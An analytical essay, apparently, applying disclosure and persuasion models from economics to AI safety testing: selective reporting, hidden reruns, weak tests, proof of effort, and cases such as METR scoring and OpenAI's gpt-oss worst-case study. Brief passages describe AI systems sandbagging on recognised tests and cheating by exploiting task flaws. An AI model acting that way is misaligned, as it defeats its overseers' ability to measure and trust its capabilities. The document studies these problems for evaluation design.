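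Liability can have the same effect, depending on what the developer is liable for. Let D be the damages it would have to pay for releasing a system with the hazard. If it has to pay whether or not it knew, its expected damages are 0.20D without an investigation and 0.06D if it looks and fixes what it finds. Looking saves it 0.14D, which may be a lot of money if the harm is severe. If it has to pay only for hazards it knew about, it has a reason not to look, because it owes nothing for an unexamined system but has to pay for a repair or face a lawsuit once it finds a hazard.

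An approval threshold can give the developer a reason to investigate, because its payoff no longer changes in a straight line with the probability of a hazard. Suppose a regulator allows a release, worth W to the developer, only if that probability is below 10%. Without an investigation, the probability is 20%, so the regulator blocks the release. With one, the developer has an 86% chance of a clean result, which lowers the probability to 7% and secures approval. The investigation is therefore worth 0.86W to the developer, even though everyone can see that it took place.

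An overt investigation helps the developer only if the regulator's threshold is in the right range. If the regulator accepts any risk below 25%, the developer already has approval, so it gains nothing by investigating overtly and has a 14% chance of losing that approval. If the regulator requires a risk below 5%, a clean result from this investigation isn't enough, because the detection power would have to be at least 79%.

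Disagreement with outsiders can also give a developer a motive to investigate in public or to avoid doing so. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two people start with different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to his own view. A developer that puts the hazard at 5% while outsiders put it at 20% expects an overt investigation to raise their confidence in its safety from 80% to about 90%, and will pay up to 0.10V for that. A developer more worried than outsiders expects an overt investigation to lower their confidence, so the developers with the most reason to investigate may be the least willing to do it in public.

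### Choosing a test that is just good enough

An approval threshold gives developers a reason to investigate, but not as thoroughly as they can. With a threshold of 10%, a test with a detection power of 56% is enough to meet it. Because this weaker test is less likely to find a hazard, the developer wins approval 89% of the time instead of 86%. If the regulator can't see how thorough the test was, the developer has an incentive to weaken it further.

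*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) analyses this temptation. The sender can secretly learn as much or as little as it likes, for free, but can prove only some of what it learns. In the paper's example, there is a 25% chance that the state is good. The sender's payoff is 0 if the receiver's probability of a good state is below 40%, 1 if it is at least 40% but below 80%, and 3 if it is 80% or more. The sender can either prove that the probability of a good state is at least 50% or stay silent.

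If the receiver could see the test, the sender would choose one that ends at either 0% or 80%. It would reach 80% about 31% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.94. If the test is secret, this plan fails because the proof of "at least 50%" looks the same whether the sender reached 80% or 70%. Since 70% is easier to reach, the sender would lower its standard. The receiver foresees this and takes the proof to mean exactly 50%. The sender then runs a test that ends at either 0% or 50%, for an average payoff of only 0.50.

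Escudé shows that this pattern is general. If the sender can prove something that improves its payoff even when the receiver interprets it as sceptically as possible, then in every equilibrium the receiver puts the worst possible interpretation on each message and the sender reveals everything it has learned. The sender influences the receiver only through what it chooses not to find out. Escudé's 2024 version of *Covert Learning and Disclosure* calls this remaining "selectively ignorant". If the sender can't prove anything that good, its preferred equilibrium is one in which it learns nothing.

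The sender in the example would therefore welcome a stricter certificate. If it could also prove that the probability is at least 90%, it would aim for that, succeed 28% of the time and average 0.83. A safety developer is in a similar position if outsiders can't tell its weak tests from its strong ones, and it might gain from an auditor who could.

Escudé's model differs from the running example mainly in that the sender learns for free. Free learning removes the pattern in which nobody looks, just as a cost below 0.11V does. It also removes the pooling in Dye's model, because nobody has to stay uninformed and outsiders can again read silence as the worst news. Escudé also lets the sender choose the detection power, which the running example fixes at 70%.

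Escudé also finds that the receiver does best when only conclusive good news can be proved, because the sender must then learn the full truth before it can prove anything. For AI safety, that would mean accepting only certainty that the hazard is absent. No investigation with a detection power below 100% can provide that certainty, and since real investigations cost money, most developers would probably give up.

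### When effort comes in degrees

In the running example, a developer either pays for the whole investigation or does nothing, but in practice it can investigate for a day or a year. In *Investment in Concealable Information*, Xu and Suen (2012) let the sender choose its effort, defined as its chance of obtaining evidence. The receiver can't see the effort or tell whether a silent sender has any evidence. A sender that hides bad evidence faces an expected penalty, since someone may find out.

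As in the running example, the sender gains more from looking the more outsiders expect it to look. Yet Xu and Suen find only one equilibrium, in which the sender always makes some effort. One reason is that the first bit of effort is almost no burden in their model, so some effort is always better than none. The other is that good and bad news are equally likely, so the gain from looking can only double as expectations rise. In the running example it rises sevenfold, because clean results are so common that outsiders soon become suspicious of silence.

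The running example therefore still has two patterns when effort can vary. Suppose a developer can spend 0.25e²V to have a chance e of completing the investigation, where e is its effort. If outsiders expect an effort of 30%, each developer chooses 30%. If they expect 100%, each developer chooses 100%. In the low-effort pattern, every developer now looks a little instead of not looking at all, which is probably closer to how an industry with weak expectations would behave.

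In Xu and Suen's model, raising the penalty for hiding evidence always reduces the effort the sender puts into investigating. The sender investigates in the hope of publishing good news and hiding bad news, so a penalty for hiding makes investigating less attractive. If the cost of effort is quadratic, a higher penalty also makes the sender hide bad evidence more often. Outsiders think the sender is less likely to know anything, so they are less suspicious of silence, and hiding becomes more attractive. For example, if evidence is right 90% of the time and the cost of effort is 0.16 times the square of effort, their formulas imply that raising the penalty from 0.10 to 0.15 cuts effort from 94% to 78% and raises the chance that the sender hides bad evidence from 40% to 93%.

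This result concerns penalties for concealment, not liability for harm. It also assumes that the sender gains nothing from the truth except a better reputation. A developer that could fix what it found would still have a reason to look, even with a higher penalty.

### When others are looking too

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, extended this work to several experts who investigate the same question. Each can hide evidence but not fake it, and each expert's payoff depends only, and again linearly, on what the decision maker believes. The more one expert investigates, the less the others want to, whether they are on the same side or opposed.

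When an expert has nothing to show, the decision maker suspects him of hiding something. If other experts also report, their evidence will on average correct some of that suspicion, so he has less to lose by not investigating.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose outsiders expect 90% of developers to look, which makes looking worth 0.50V. Now add an independent evaluator that tests every system with the same 70% detection power and publishes every result. A developer that hasn't looked has an 86% chance of getting a clean result from the evaluator, which would help reassure outsiders. If outsiders' expectations stay the same, the developer's gain from looking falls to 0.27V. If looking costs 0.30V, the developer would stop investigating and rely on the evaluator.

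Kartik and colleagues conclude that a decision maker can be better off with one well-informed expert than with several who each know less. This is not always the case, because an extra investigator also brings extra evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) finds that extra senders can also affect the decision to publish in either direction. They make each sender less willing to disclose when disclosure is costly, and more willing when concealment is costly.

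## How much does “we found nothing” show?

A published clean result is only as informative as the search behind it. Take a weaker test than the one in the running example: it catches a hazardous system half the time and never raises a false alarm. The prior is still 20%. If the developer runs the test once and publishes the clean result, the probability of a hazard falls to 11%:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 11%

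Now suppose the developer runs the test five times, with independent results, and publishes one clean result without mentioning the other runs. If the system is hazardous, all five runs will detect the hazard only 3% of the time, so the developer will almost always have a clean result to publish. Outsiders who know about this practice should therefore put the probability of a hazard at 19.5%, almost where they started. If all five runs come out clean and the developer publishes them all, the probability falls to 0.8%.

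| Number of runs | Hazard probability after one clean result picked from the runs | Hazard probability if every run is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 16% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 18% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.02% |

Every row of the middle column shows the same report, of one test that found no hazard. Since the test never raises a false alarm, a developer with even one bad run knows that the hazard is there, and publishing only a clean run is concealment. Real tests can raise false alarms, so a developer may honestly believe that an alarming result was a fluke or that a badly written prompt caused it, and run the test again, but readers of the final report are still misled.

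The right-hand column holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose instead that the test always catches the same half of hazards and always misses the rest, because it doesn't cover the relevant scenario. The first clean result still lowers the probability to 11%, but the next four don't lower it further. In practice, repeated tests probably fall between these two cases, since they share testers, tools and assumptions. Clean results from five teams with different methods provide stronger evidence than five clean runs by one team.

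### When outsiders don't know how many tests there were

Outsiders can sometimes work out how many tests a developer ran even if the developer doesn't tell them. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a biased sender who hides how much research they did and can choose which results to report. The receiver can deduce the amount of research and treats any missing result as unfavourable. Unraveling then applies to each result in turn, so the sender discloses everything.

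Outsiders' suspicion of missing results is expensive for the developer. Suppose outsiders expect five tests, and the developer again earns V from a completely trusted system. After four clean results, the probability of a hazard is 1.5%, and a fifth would lower it to 0.8%, so outsiders learn very little from the fifth test. But if the developer publishes only four results, outsiders will assume that the fifth test found the hazard, and the developer will earn nothing. The fifth test is therefore worth about 0.98V to the developer.

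Henry found that the sender is worse off when the receiver can't see how much research it has done, because it then has to do more. The extra research can benefit society, so a rule that forces senders to publish all their results can leave society worse off. A developer bound by such a rule could run two tests, report both and be believed, so it would have less reason to run more. Henry also found cases in which the sender does withhold evidence, and the rule is more attractive in those cases.

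Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, point out a weakness in the idea that outsiders can deduce the number of tests. A sender who planned ten experiments and has already had too many bad results has no reason to pay for the rest, and nobody would see the sender stop. If the sender decides after each result whether to continue, the number of experiments depends on luck, so outsiders can't deduce it even if they know the sender's plan.

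Suppose developers test each system until they get a clean result, up to five times. Of 1,000 systems, 900 pass the first time and about 94 more pass on a later try. So nine in ten of the published results come from a first test, but readers can't tell which ones. Of the 994 systems that pass, 194 have the hazard.

Outsiders can ask for more clean results. In *Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014), a sender who can hide unfavourable results can still persuade the receiver by showing enough favourable ones, if each is precise enough. This can work because favourable results cost more to collect when the truth is unfavourable.

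Suppose a regulator approves a release after seeing a set number of clean results, and approval is worth the cost of seven tests to the developer. Once a test has found the hazard, each further clean result takes two tests on average. If the regulator asks for one clean result, carrying on is always worthwhile, so every hazardous system eventually wins approval and the clean result is no evidence of safety. If it asks for five, a developer that still needs four or five when it finds the hazard will give up. Three-quarters of hazardous systems drop out this way, and the probability of a hazard after five clean results is about 6%. That is well above the 0.8% if the developer had run only five tests and all were clean, but far below the 20% before testing.

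If approval were worth more than ten tests, no developer would give up and the five results would be worthless as evidence. Felgenhauer and Schulte likewise found that a sender that can show only a limited number of results cannot persuade anyone if it has too much at stake. Releasing a leading AI model is worth far more than one more run of an automated test, so a handful of clean automated results should not reassure anyone who suspects that the developer chose which results to show. A developer would find it much harder to repeat a laboratory trial until it got the result it wanted.

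High stakes are less of a problem if the sender can make its tests stronger. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the sender chooses the design of each experiment. When it experiments privately, it persuades the receiver less often than it would if its experiments were public, but the receiver gets better information. In this model, the receiver's decision improves as the sender's stakes rise.

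The more hidden tests a receiver suspects, the stronger a result has to be. A result's face value, a term from Felgenhauer and Xu, is the strength it would have if it were the only result. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad and will adopt it only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. The number of experiments the seller can run is random and hidden from the buyer. If the seller could run only one, a favourable result with a face value of 75% would be enough. If it can run an average of two, the paper's formula requires a face value of 83%, and for an average of ten, 95%. In each case, after allowing for selection, the buyer is exactly 75% sure that the product is good.

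Arieli and Stewart prove that, under fairly general conditions, the seller does as well in this setting as if it had to announce its experiment beforehand and publish whatever came out. The buyer isn't fooled, but she has to know how likely each number of experiments is. An outsider who doesn't know whether an AI developer usually runs two versions of a test or two hundred can't work out how much to discount the reported result.

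One partial remedy is to make developers publish results in order. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* analyses a rule under which a sender who reveals one result must also reveal all earlier ones. This prevents a developer from repeating tests until it gets a clean result and publishing only that one, but the developer can still withhold a bad result and everything after it.

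In the paper's example, a professor wants a pay rise, and his dean at first thinks there is a 20% chance that his research is good. She gives a small rise if her estimate reaches 40% and a large one if it reaches 80%. He values the large rise only a fifth more than the small one. If she could see his experiments, he would choose one that moves her estimate to either 0% or 40%, and he would get the small rise half the time. If he could experiment in private, he would follow a 40% result with a second, decisive experiment and publish that only if it went well. The dean expects this, so she gives no rise for a 40% result alone. His best choice is then a single stronger experiment that moves her estimate to either 0% or 80%, after which he has nothing to gain from further experiments. He gets a rise less often, 25% of the time by the paper's probabilities (the draft prints 40%), but the dean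 gets better evidence.

### When secrecy leads to more testing

As in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, outsiders can gain from hidden tests even when the company itself cares about safety. In Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2020), a company and a regulator both want safe products approved and dangerous ones rejected, but the regulator demands more certainty before approving. Testing is free until a deadline, but the company may stop early if others can see its results.

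A simplified version shows why. Suppose 80 of 100 systems are safe. The regulator approves a system if it is at least 75% sure the system is safe, while the developer would release at 40%. One more test would prove 64 systems safe and 10 dangerous. The other 26, of which 16 are safe, would get an ambiguous result. Each of those 26 would then have a 62% chance of being safe, which is enough for the developer but not for the regulator.

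| Developer's choice | Systems released | Hazardous systems released | Harmless systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further test | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Test in public | 64 | 0 | 16 |
| Test in private and withdraw only systems proved dangerous | 90 | 10 | 0 |

A developer with a 40% standard considers losing a harmless system 1.5 times as bad as releasing a hazardous one. It would skip the test if it had to run it in public, but it will run the test in private. Private testing cuts hazardous releases from 20 to 10, so the regulator gains too. A developer with a 60% standard would test even in public, so secrecy would add no testing and would let through 10 hazardous systems that the regulator would have stopped.

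Herresthal proves that, when a regulator is initially inclined to approve, hidden testing is better for both the company and the regulator if their safety standards are far enough apart, but worse for the regulator if they are close. She applies this result to public registers of drug trials, which campaigners have demanded because companies hide unfavourable trials. A register helps when the standards are close, but it may lead a company with a much lower standard than the regulator's to stop running safety studies altogether.

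The result holds only if an inconclusive test is bad news. Herresthal notes that if the absence of a signal were good news, the company would always test and the regulator could never gain from secrecy. In the running example a clean result is good news, so her argument gives no reason to hide such tests. It fits better where a test can show partial signs of danger, for example when a model completes most steps of a cyberattack but fails at the last one.

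Registering a test before running it also prevents selective reporting, but *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) shows a drawback when researchers can fake results. In one numerical example, a researcher without preregistration runs up to four experiments in search of a publishable result, then gives up without faking one. Under preregistration he is allowed only one experiment, and if it fails, he fakes the result because he is still fairly hopeful that his claim is true. The measure of publication quality falls from 0.204 to 0, the level it would have if journals published every claim, true or false. By the paper's formula, preregistration would have raised it to 0.3 if the researcher were honest.

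### Weak tests chosen on purpose

A developer that has to publish every result can still choose what kind of test to run. In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, every available test may return no verifiable result, and a seller with a bad result can pretend to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the result.

They show that the seller picks whichever test makes buyers think worst of a silent seller, which they call the minimum principle. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and a pass/fail test produces a result half the time. If buyers know which test was used, they value a silent seller's product at 0.425 when the pass mark is 0.60 and at 0.41 when it is 0.41. If they expect the harder test, a seller can secretly switch to the easier one and still receive 0.425 when it stays silent, though its product is then worth only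 0.41 on average. So buyers can't go on expecting the harder test. With a test that returned a result 90% of the time, buyers could value a silent seller's product as low as 0.24, and the seller would prefer that test to either of the others. The principle therefore favours reliable and accurate tests, but also low pass marks.

Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, takes the reliability of testing as given and lets the sender design the test freely. If reliability is low, the sender always chooses a pass/fail test. As reliability improves, the pass mark rises if outsiders can see which test the sender chose and falls if they can't. It falls because outsiders grow more suspicious of silence, so the sender wants to pass more often. At low reliability, the pass mark is still higher when outsiders can't see the test than when they can.

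In both models, a test that returns nothing gives the sender nothing to show. In AI safety testing, however, the developer can often publish a search that finds nothing as a clean result. This removes the incentive to choose reliable tests, because tests that can find less come out clean more often.

In the running example, suppose outsiders believe a developer's test has a detection power of 70%, but the developer quietly uses one with 10%. The developer then gets a clean result 98% of the time instead of 86%. After a clean result, outsiders put the probability of a hazard at 7% when it is really 18%.

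Outsiders who expect this will stop believing the 70% and, like the receiver in Escudé's model, read the claim as sceptically as possible. A developer can truthfully announce "we found nothing" after a test that could never have found anything, so on that reading the announcement leaves the probability at 20%. To lower it, the developer has to publish something that a useless test couldn't have produced, such as results showing that the same test detects the ability in systems known to have it. If outsiders could verify a detection power of at least 50%, a clean result would bring the probability down to 11% or less.

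### What a model's failures can show

Even a developer that wants a strong test may not know how strong its test is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more thorough testing still can't put an upper bound on a system's abilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the system can do.

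Their main example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. If the danger threshold had been 50%, the model would have passed the first test despite being capable of scoring well above the threshold.

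Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse, because testers only need to find everything an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it can do. Testers can also have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on the dangerous skill. These advantages mostly disappear if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for anyone to download.

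The authors think a clean result is much weaker evidence when a system might act against its developers' wishes. Such a system might recognise a test and deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Repeated tests would also no longer be independent. A system that recognises one test of its hacking skills will probably recognise the next four, so five clean results would reassure outsiders little more than one.

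The claim that tests can't establish an upper bound is right if "establish" means "prove". But outsiders who use Bayes' rule don't need proof, since even an imperfect test that finds nothing can lower their estimate of the probability of a hazard. It is harder to estimate how likely the test was to detect a hazard if there was one. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that testers can be badly wrong about this, and they may find out only when somebody builds a better test.

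### A null result in a biology laboratory

Outsiders can calculate, at least roughly, a human trial's power to detect an effect. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. The primary endpoint, or main outcome, was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

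With 153 participants, those percentages correspond to 4 successes out of 77 and 5 out of 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the main result is consistent with AI greatly reducing novices' success or nearly tripling it.

In a trial of this size, a standard significance test would detect a true doubling of the success rate only about a quarter of the time. If outsiders had given a 20% chance to a doubling and an 80% chance to no effect, the null result should lower the 20% to about 16%. One clean run of the coin-flip test at the start of this section would justify a larger change.

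Pooling the trial's separate tasks gave a more sensitive estimate, an uplift of 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric on a log scale, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all and about a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. This estimate is compatible with the main result, since completing every step is much rarer than completing one.

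About 19 in 20 novices failed with AI help, so outsiders can conclude that these models did not enable most novices to carry out the work. The models may still have given some help, and a developer that quoted only the primary endpoint would invite readers to conclude that they gave none. Someone who quoted only the 1.4 estimate would invite readers to conclude that the models did help, even though the interval includes the possibility of no effect. The trial also doesn't measure what the same models could do for trained biologists, or what later models could do for anyone.

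### One model, two very different scores

How a test is scored can change the result as much as the test itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Cheating here means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work.

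The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. The higher figure counts shortcuts as successes, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The lower figure supports at most a lower bound, which is that the model can complete without shortcuts about half of the tasks in METR's collection that would take a skilled person 11 hours. It doesn't show that the model fails at longer tasks.

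If a developer's safety framework set a danger threshold at 40 hours, the developer could use the same test results to report the model as safely below the threshold or far above it, depending on the scoring rule. Choosing the rule after seeing the results would have the same effect as picking one clean result from several hidden runs, and a complete list of the tests would not reveal it. Outsiders would need to know the scoring rule and when the developer chose it. They would also need to know how often the model cheated, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in its own test has shown an ability that matters for cybersecurity.

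## Can proof of cost show how hard a developer looked?

Outsiders can rarely check how likely a test was to find a hazard, but it may be easier to check what the developer spent, because a cloud-computing provider or contractor has its own copy of the bill. Whether the bill helps them depends on which of three roles the cost plays.

A high cost deters developers from investigating. It can also signal a developer's confidence in its system, if a less confident developer would not have paid it. And it can be evidence of an investigation's power to detect problems, because thorough searches use more computing time and more people than cursory ones. Suppose a government gave developers free computing time for safety tests. The price would no longer deter them, and using the time would no longer show that a developer was willing to risk its own money. But a log of a thousand hours of testing would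 be as good evidence of thoroughness as before.

### When spending signals confidence

Spending can signal only what a developer already knows, and in the running example the developer starts out knowing no more than outsiders. Suppose instead that, based on their engineers' hunches, half of developers put the probability of a hazard at 5% and the other half put it at 35%, and outsiders can't tell which are which.

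Burning money wouldn't help confident developers stand out. If outsiders believe a developer is confident, its payoff rises from 0.65V to 0.95V, where V is the value of complete trust, regardless of what it privately believes. Both kinds of developer would therefore pay up to 0.30V for that reputation.

A thorough public investigation can distinguish confident developers from worried ones because it might find a problem. The chance of a finding is 3.5% for a confident developer and 24.5% for a worried one. If outsiders assume that only confident developers investigate, investigating is worth 0.30V to a confident developer but only 0.09V to a worried one. When the investigation costs between those amounts, outsiders can infer that a developer is confident from its decision to investigate, before seeing any result. When it costs less than 0.09V, worried developers investigate too.

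The developer that spends the most on a safety investigation may be the one most worried about its system, because a developer that intends to fix problems gains most from a search when it expects to find some. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends costly signals as a tool of AI policy but acknowledges that they can be noisy and confuse some audiences.

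### What receipts add to a clean result

Cost is more useful as evidence of detection power. Suppose some developers run the thorough investigation, with a detection power of 70%, and others a cursory one with 20%. After a clean result from a cursory search, the probability of a hazard is

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.16 / 0.96 ≈ 17%

A clean report leaves a 7% chance of a hazard if the search was thorough and 17% if it was cursory. If outsiders think half of all reports are cursory and can't tell which, they put the chance at 12% after an unverified clean report. A developer can lower that estimate to 7% by showing receipts for a thorough search. Once thorough developers routinely do this, unraveling applies to effort, because outsiders conclude that a report without receipts came from a cursory search and raise their estimate to 17%.

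As with results, the process can stall if proof is expensive. Suppose assembling the receipts costs a developer as much as a 7-point rise in the hazard probability would. The first developer to show them gains only 5 points, so nobody starts. If everyone else already shows them, a thorough developer gains 10 points by showing them too, so it does.

### Showing the bill before or after the result

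Proof of spending can hurt a developer that has nothing good to report. When half of developers investigate and outsiders can't tell which, outsiders put the probability of a hazard at 30% if a developer stays silent. If the silent developer has provably paid for a thorough search, they put it at 100%, assuming that developers publish all their clean results.

So it matters whether the developer reveals its spending before or after it knows the outcome. The table keeps the 30% figure for silence wherever outsiders don't know about the search. It shows the developer's average payoff before subtracting the cost of searching.

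| When the developer proves its spending | Hazard probability after a clean thorough search | Hazard probability after silence | Payoff from a thorough search | Payoff from a cursory search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 30% | 0.85V | 0.87V |
| Only with a clean result | 7% | 30% | 0.90V | 0.83V |
| Before the result is known | 7% | 100% | 0.80V | 0.80V |

Without proof of cost, a cursory search is worth more to a developer than a thorough one, even if both cost the same, because it comes out clean more often and a clean result gets the same credit either way. If developers can attach proof of cost to clean results, the thorough search is worth up to 0.07V more. But if outsiders see the spending in advance, the two searches are worth the same, and a developer interested only in its reputation picks the cheaper one, or doesn't search at all if it can prove that it didn't.

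Outsiders learn more from any given search if they see its cost before its result, but developers may then run fewer and weaker searches. A developer also can't always choose when outsiders learn about a search. For example, if it recruits a hundred volunteers for a laboratory trial, people will probably hear about the trial before it has a result.

### When proof of effort backfires

*Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It* (Pavan and Tirole, 2025) studies whether people gain by proving how much they have invested in learning. In its main example, the owner of an asset such as a used car can secretly pay to find out its quality before deciding whether to sell. The more the buyer thinks the owner knows, the more he suspects that she is getting rid of a bad car, and the less he offers. At a lower price, she has more to lose by selling a good car, so she investigates harder. Pavan and Tirole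 use the term "expectation conformity" for this tendency to investigate more when others expect it.

The buyer's expectations about how hard the seller looked don't always affect her effort. If the price is so low that an owner who knew nothing about her car's quality would keep it, only owners who know their car is bad will sell. The buyer then assumes the car is bad, however hard he thinks the seller looked.

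In Pavan and Tirole's numerical example, a car's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and buyers value any car at 0.25 more than its owner does. In one equilibrium, the owner learns the quality 48% of the time and the price is 0.69. In another, she learns it 88% of the time and the price is 0.58. By the paper's formulas, her average payoff is about 0.70 in the first and 0.62 in the second. About a third of that loss is extra spending on information, and the rest comes from the buyer's suspicion. Pavan and Tirole call this an expectation trap, and the owner can fall into it even when information is free.

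Their supplement applies the same framework to a seller who chooses whether to disclose what she has learned, where staying silent takes the place of offering the car. The two self-sustaining patterns in the running example, one where nobody looks and one where everybody does, arise in much the same way.

Pavan and Tirole then let the seller prove that she investigated at least a certain amount, though not what she found. They conclude that this option mostly doesn't matter when the buyer is warier of a better-informed seller. Every level of effort that was an equilibrium without such proof remains one, and under a mild restriction on how people respond to unexpected proof, the highest and lowest equilibrium levels don't change. The seller has no reason to show that she is well informed, and would rather prove that she was too busy to look or that looking would have cost her too much.

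A developer with a clean result is in a better position than this seller because it also publishes the result its receipts support. If a developer showed only its receipts and wouldn't say what it found, outsiders would be more suspicious.

An exception arises when the other side trusts the investigator to act on what she learns. Pavan and Tirole give the example of an entrepreneur who starts a business only if it looks promising. Starting it is good news about its prospects, and better news if others know she investigated, so proof of effort can help her. A developer is in a similar position if it would cancel the release of any system in which it found a hazard. If outsiders think half of developers run the thorough search, they should put the probability of a hazard in a released system at 14%. Proof that the developer ran the search lowers this to 7%, even if the developer publishes no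 result.

An earlier model is closer to the running example. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) considers two parties to a contract, one of whom can search for a flaw. The search may miss a flaw but never raises a false alarm. Expectation conformity holds only if the searcher is more exposed than the other party to the loss from an undetected flaw. A developer that stood to lose more than its customer would search harder because the customer expected it to. However, the model has only two parties, and people outside the contract would bear most of the harm from a biological weapon.

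### What a developer can document

Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises an article on how much testing regulators should demand, which the firm's chief executive co-wrote. It lists computing, development effort and disruption to infrastructure or deployment among the costs of an evaluation. Disruption leaves no invoice. Other costs leave records that outsiders could check, to varying degrees:

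| Record | Who else could confirm it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing logs | A cloud provider, if the developer rents its computers | Whether the run was a safety test or ordinary product work |
| Staff hours | Usually nobody outside the company | How skilled the staff were and what they tried |
| Participants in a human trial | The participants and any ethics board | Whether the tasks resembled the real threat |
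| Contractors' invoices | The contractor | How much access the contractor had |

A large developer that owns its data centres can offer only its own logs as evidence of how much computing it used. Computing is probably also the easiest cost to relabel, since further training for a safety test looks much like further training for a product.

Some official guidance already refers to these inputs. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate time, computing budgets and staffing. A developer could publish each of these as a number. For the developer's own tests, the code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely misusers could do. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025)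 lists this requirement alongside what companies report, such as flexible limits on computing in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in weapons-related ones. Such reports describe some of the method but not how much the developer spent on it.

Published cost figures are rare, and most are for work other than safety investigations. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of AI agents, or less than $2 a run. Those runs tested ordinary abilities such as coding and customer service, so the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a laboratory trial or months of expert red-teaming.

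The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest rules then under discussion would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules. Its estimate is a forecast of compliance costs made before the law was final, not a record of what anyone spent on tests.

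### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI published an unusually full account of the effort behind a reassuring result. It was about to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, so safety tests of the released version would not have shown how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and reported the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

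They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology results show how much a cursory test could have missed. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. But the retrained version did no better overall than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level. The two also performed roughly equally in tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit.

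In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and in five simulated networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The team tried several other elicitation methods, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

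Wallace and colleagues mention a hypothetical attacker's computing budget of at least a million dollars, but they do not report OpenAI's own spending or staff hours. Readers can still judge the investigation's detection power better from their account than from a cost figure, because they describe which methods they tried and which ones failed. They also acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their software tools were basic, and that they did not try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

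Because gpt-oss is public, a well-funded sceptic could repeat much of the work, though without OpenAI's internal training system. OpenAI described its methods only at a high level, to avoid helping attackers. It published the account after it knew the results, which had contributed to its decision to release the model. If the results had been worse, OpenAI could have shelved the model and said nothing about the search.

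### Padded and misdirected spending

A developer can spend a great deal and still learn little. In their model, Whitmeyer and Zhang make better tests cost more, but they note that DeMarzo and colleagues give every test the same cost. If all tests cost the same, proof of cost shows only that a test took place. Even if better tests cost more, an expensive one may be informative about the wrong question.

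A developer can waste computing time in good faith. In OpenAI's biology tests, having many copies of the model vote on each answer used more computing time without improving the score. Low spending can also mislead anyone who judges effort by cost. Hugging Face describes how researchers cut one collection of test questions from 29,000 to 180, because a small subset was enough to rank the models. A developer that used such a shortcut could look careless beside one that ran every question. However, the shortcut works much less well for tests of agents, and a test that ranks models well could still miss a rare hazard.

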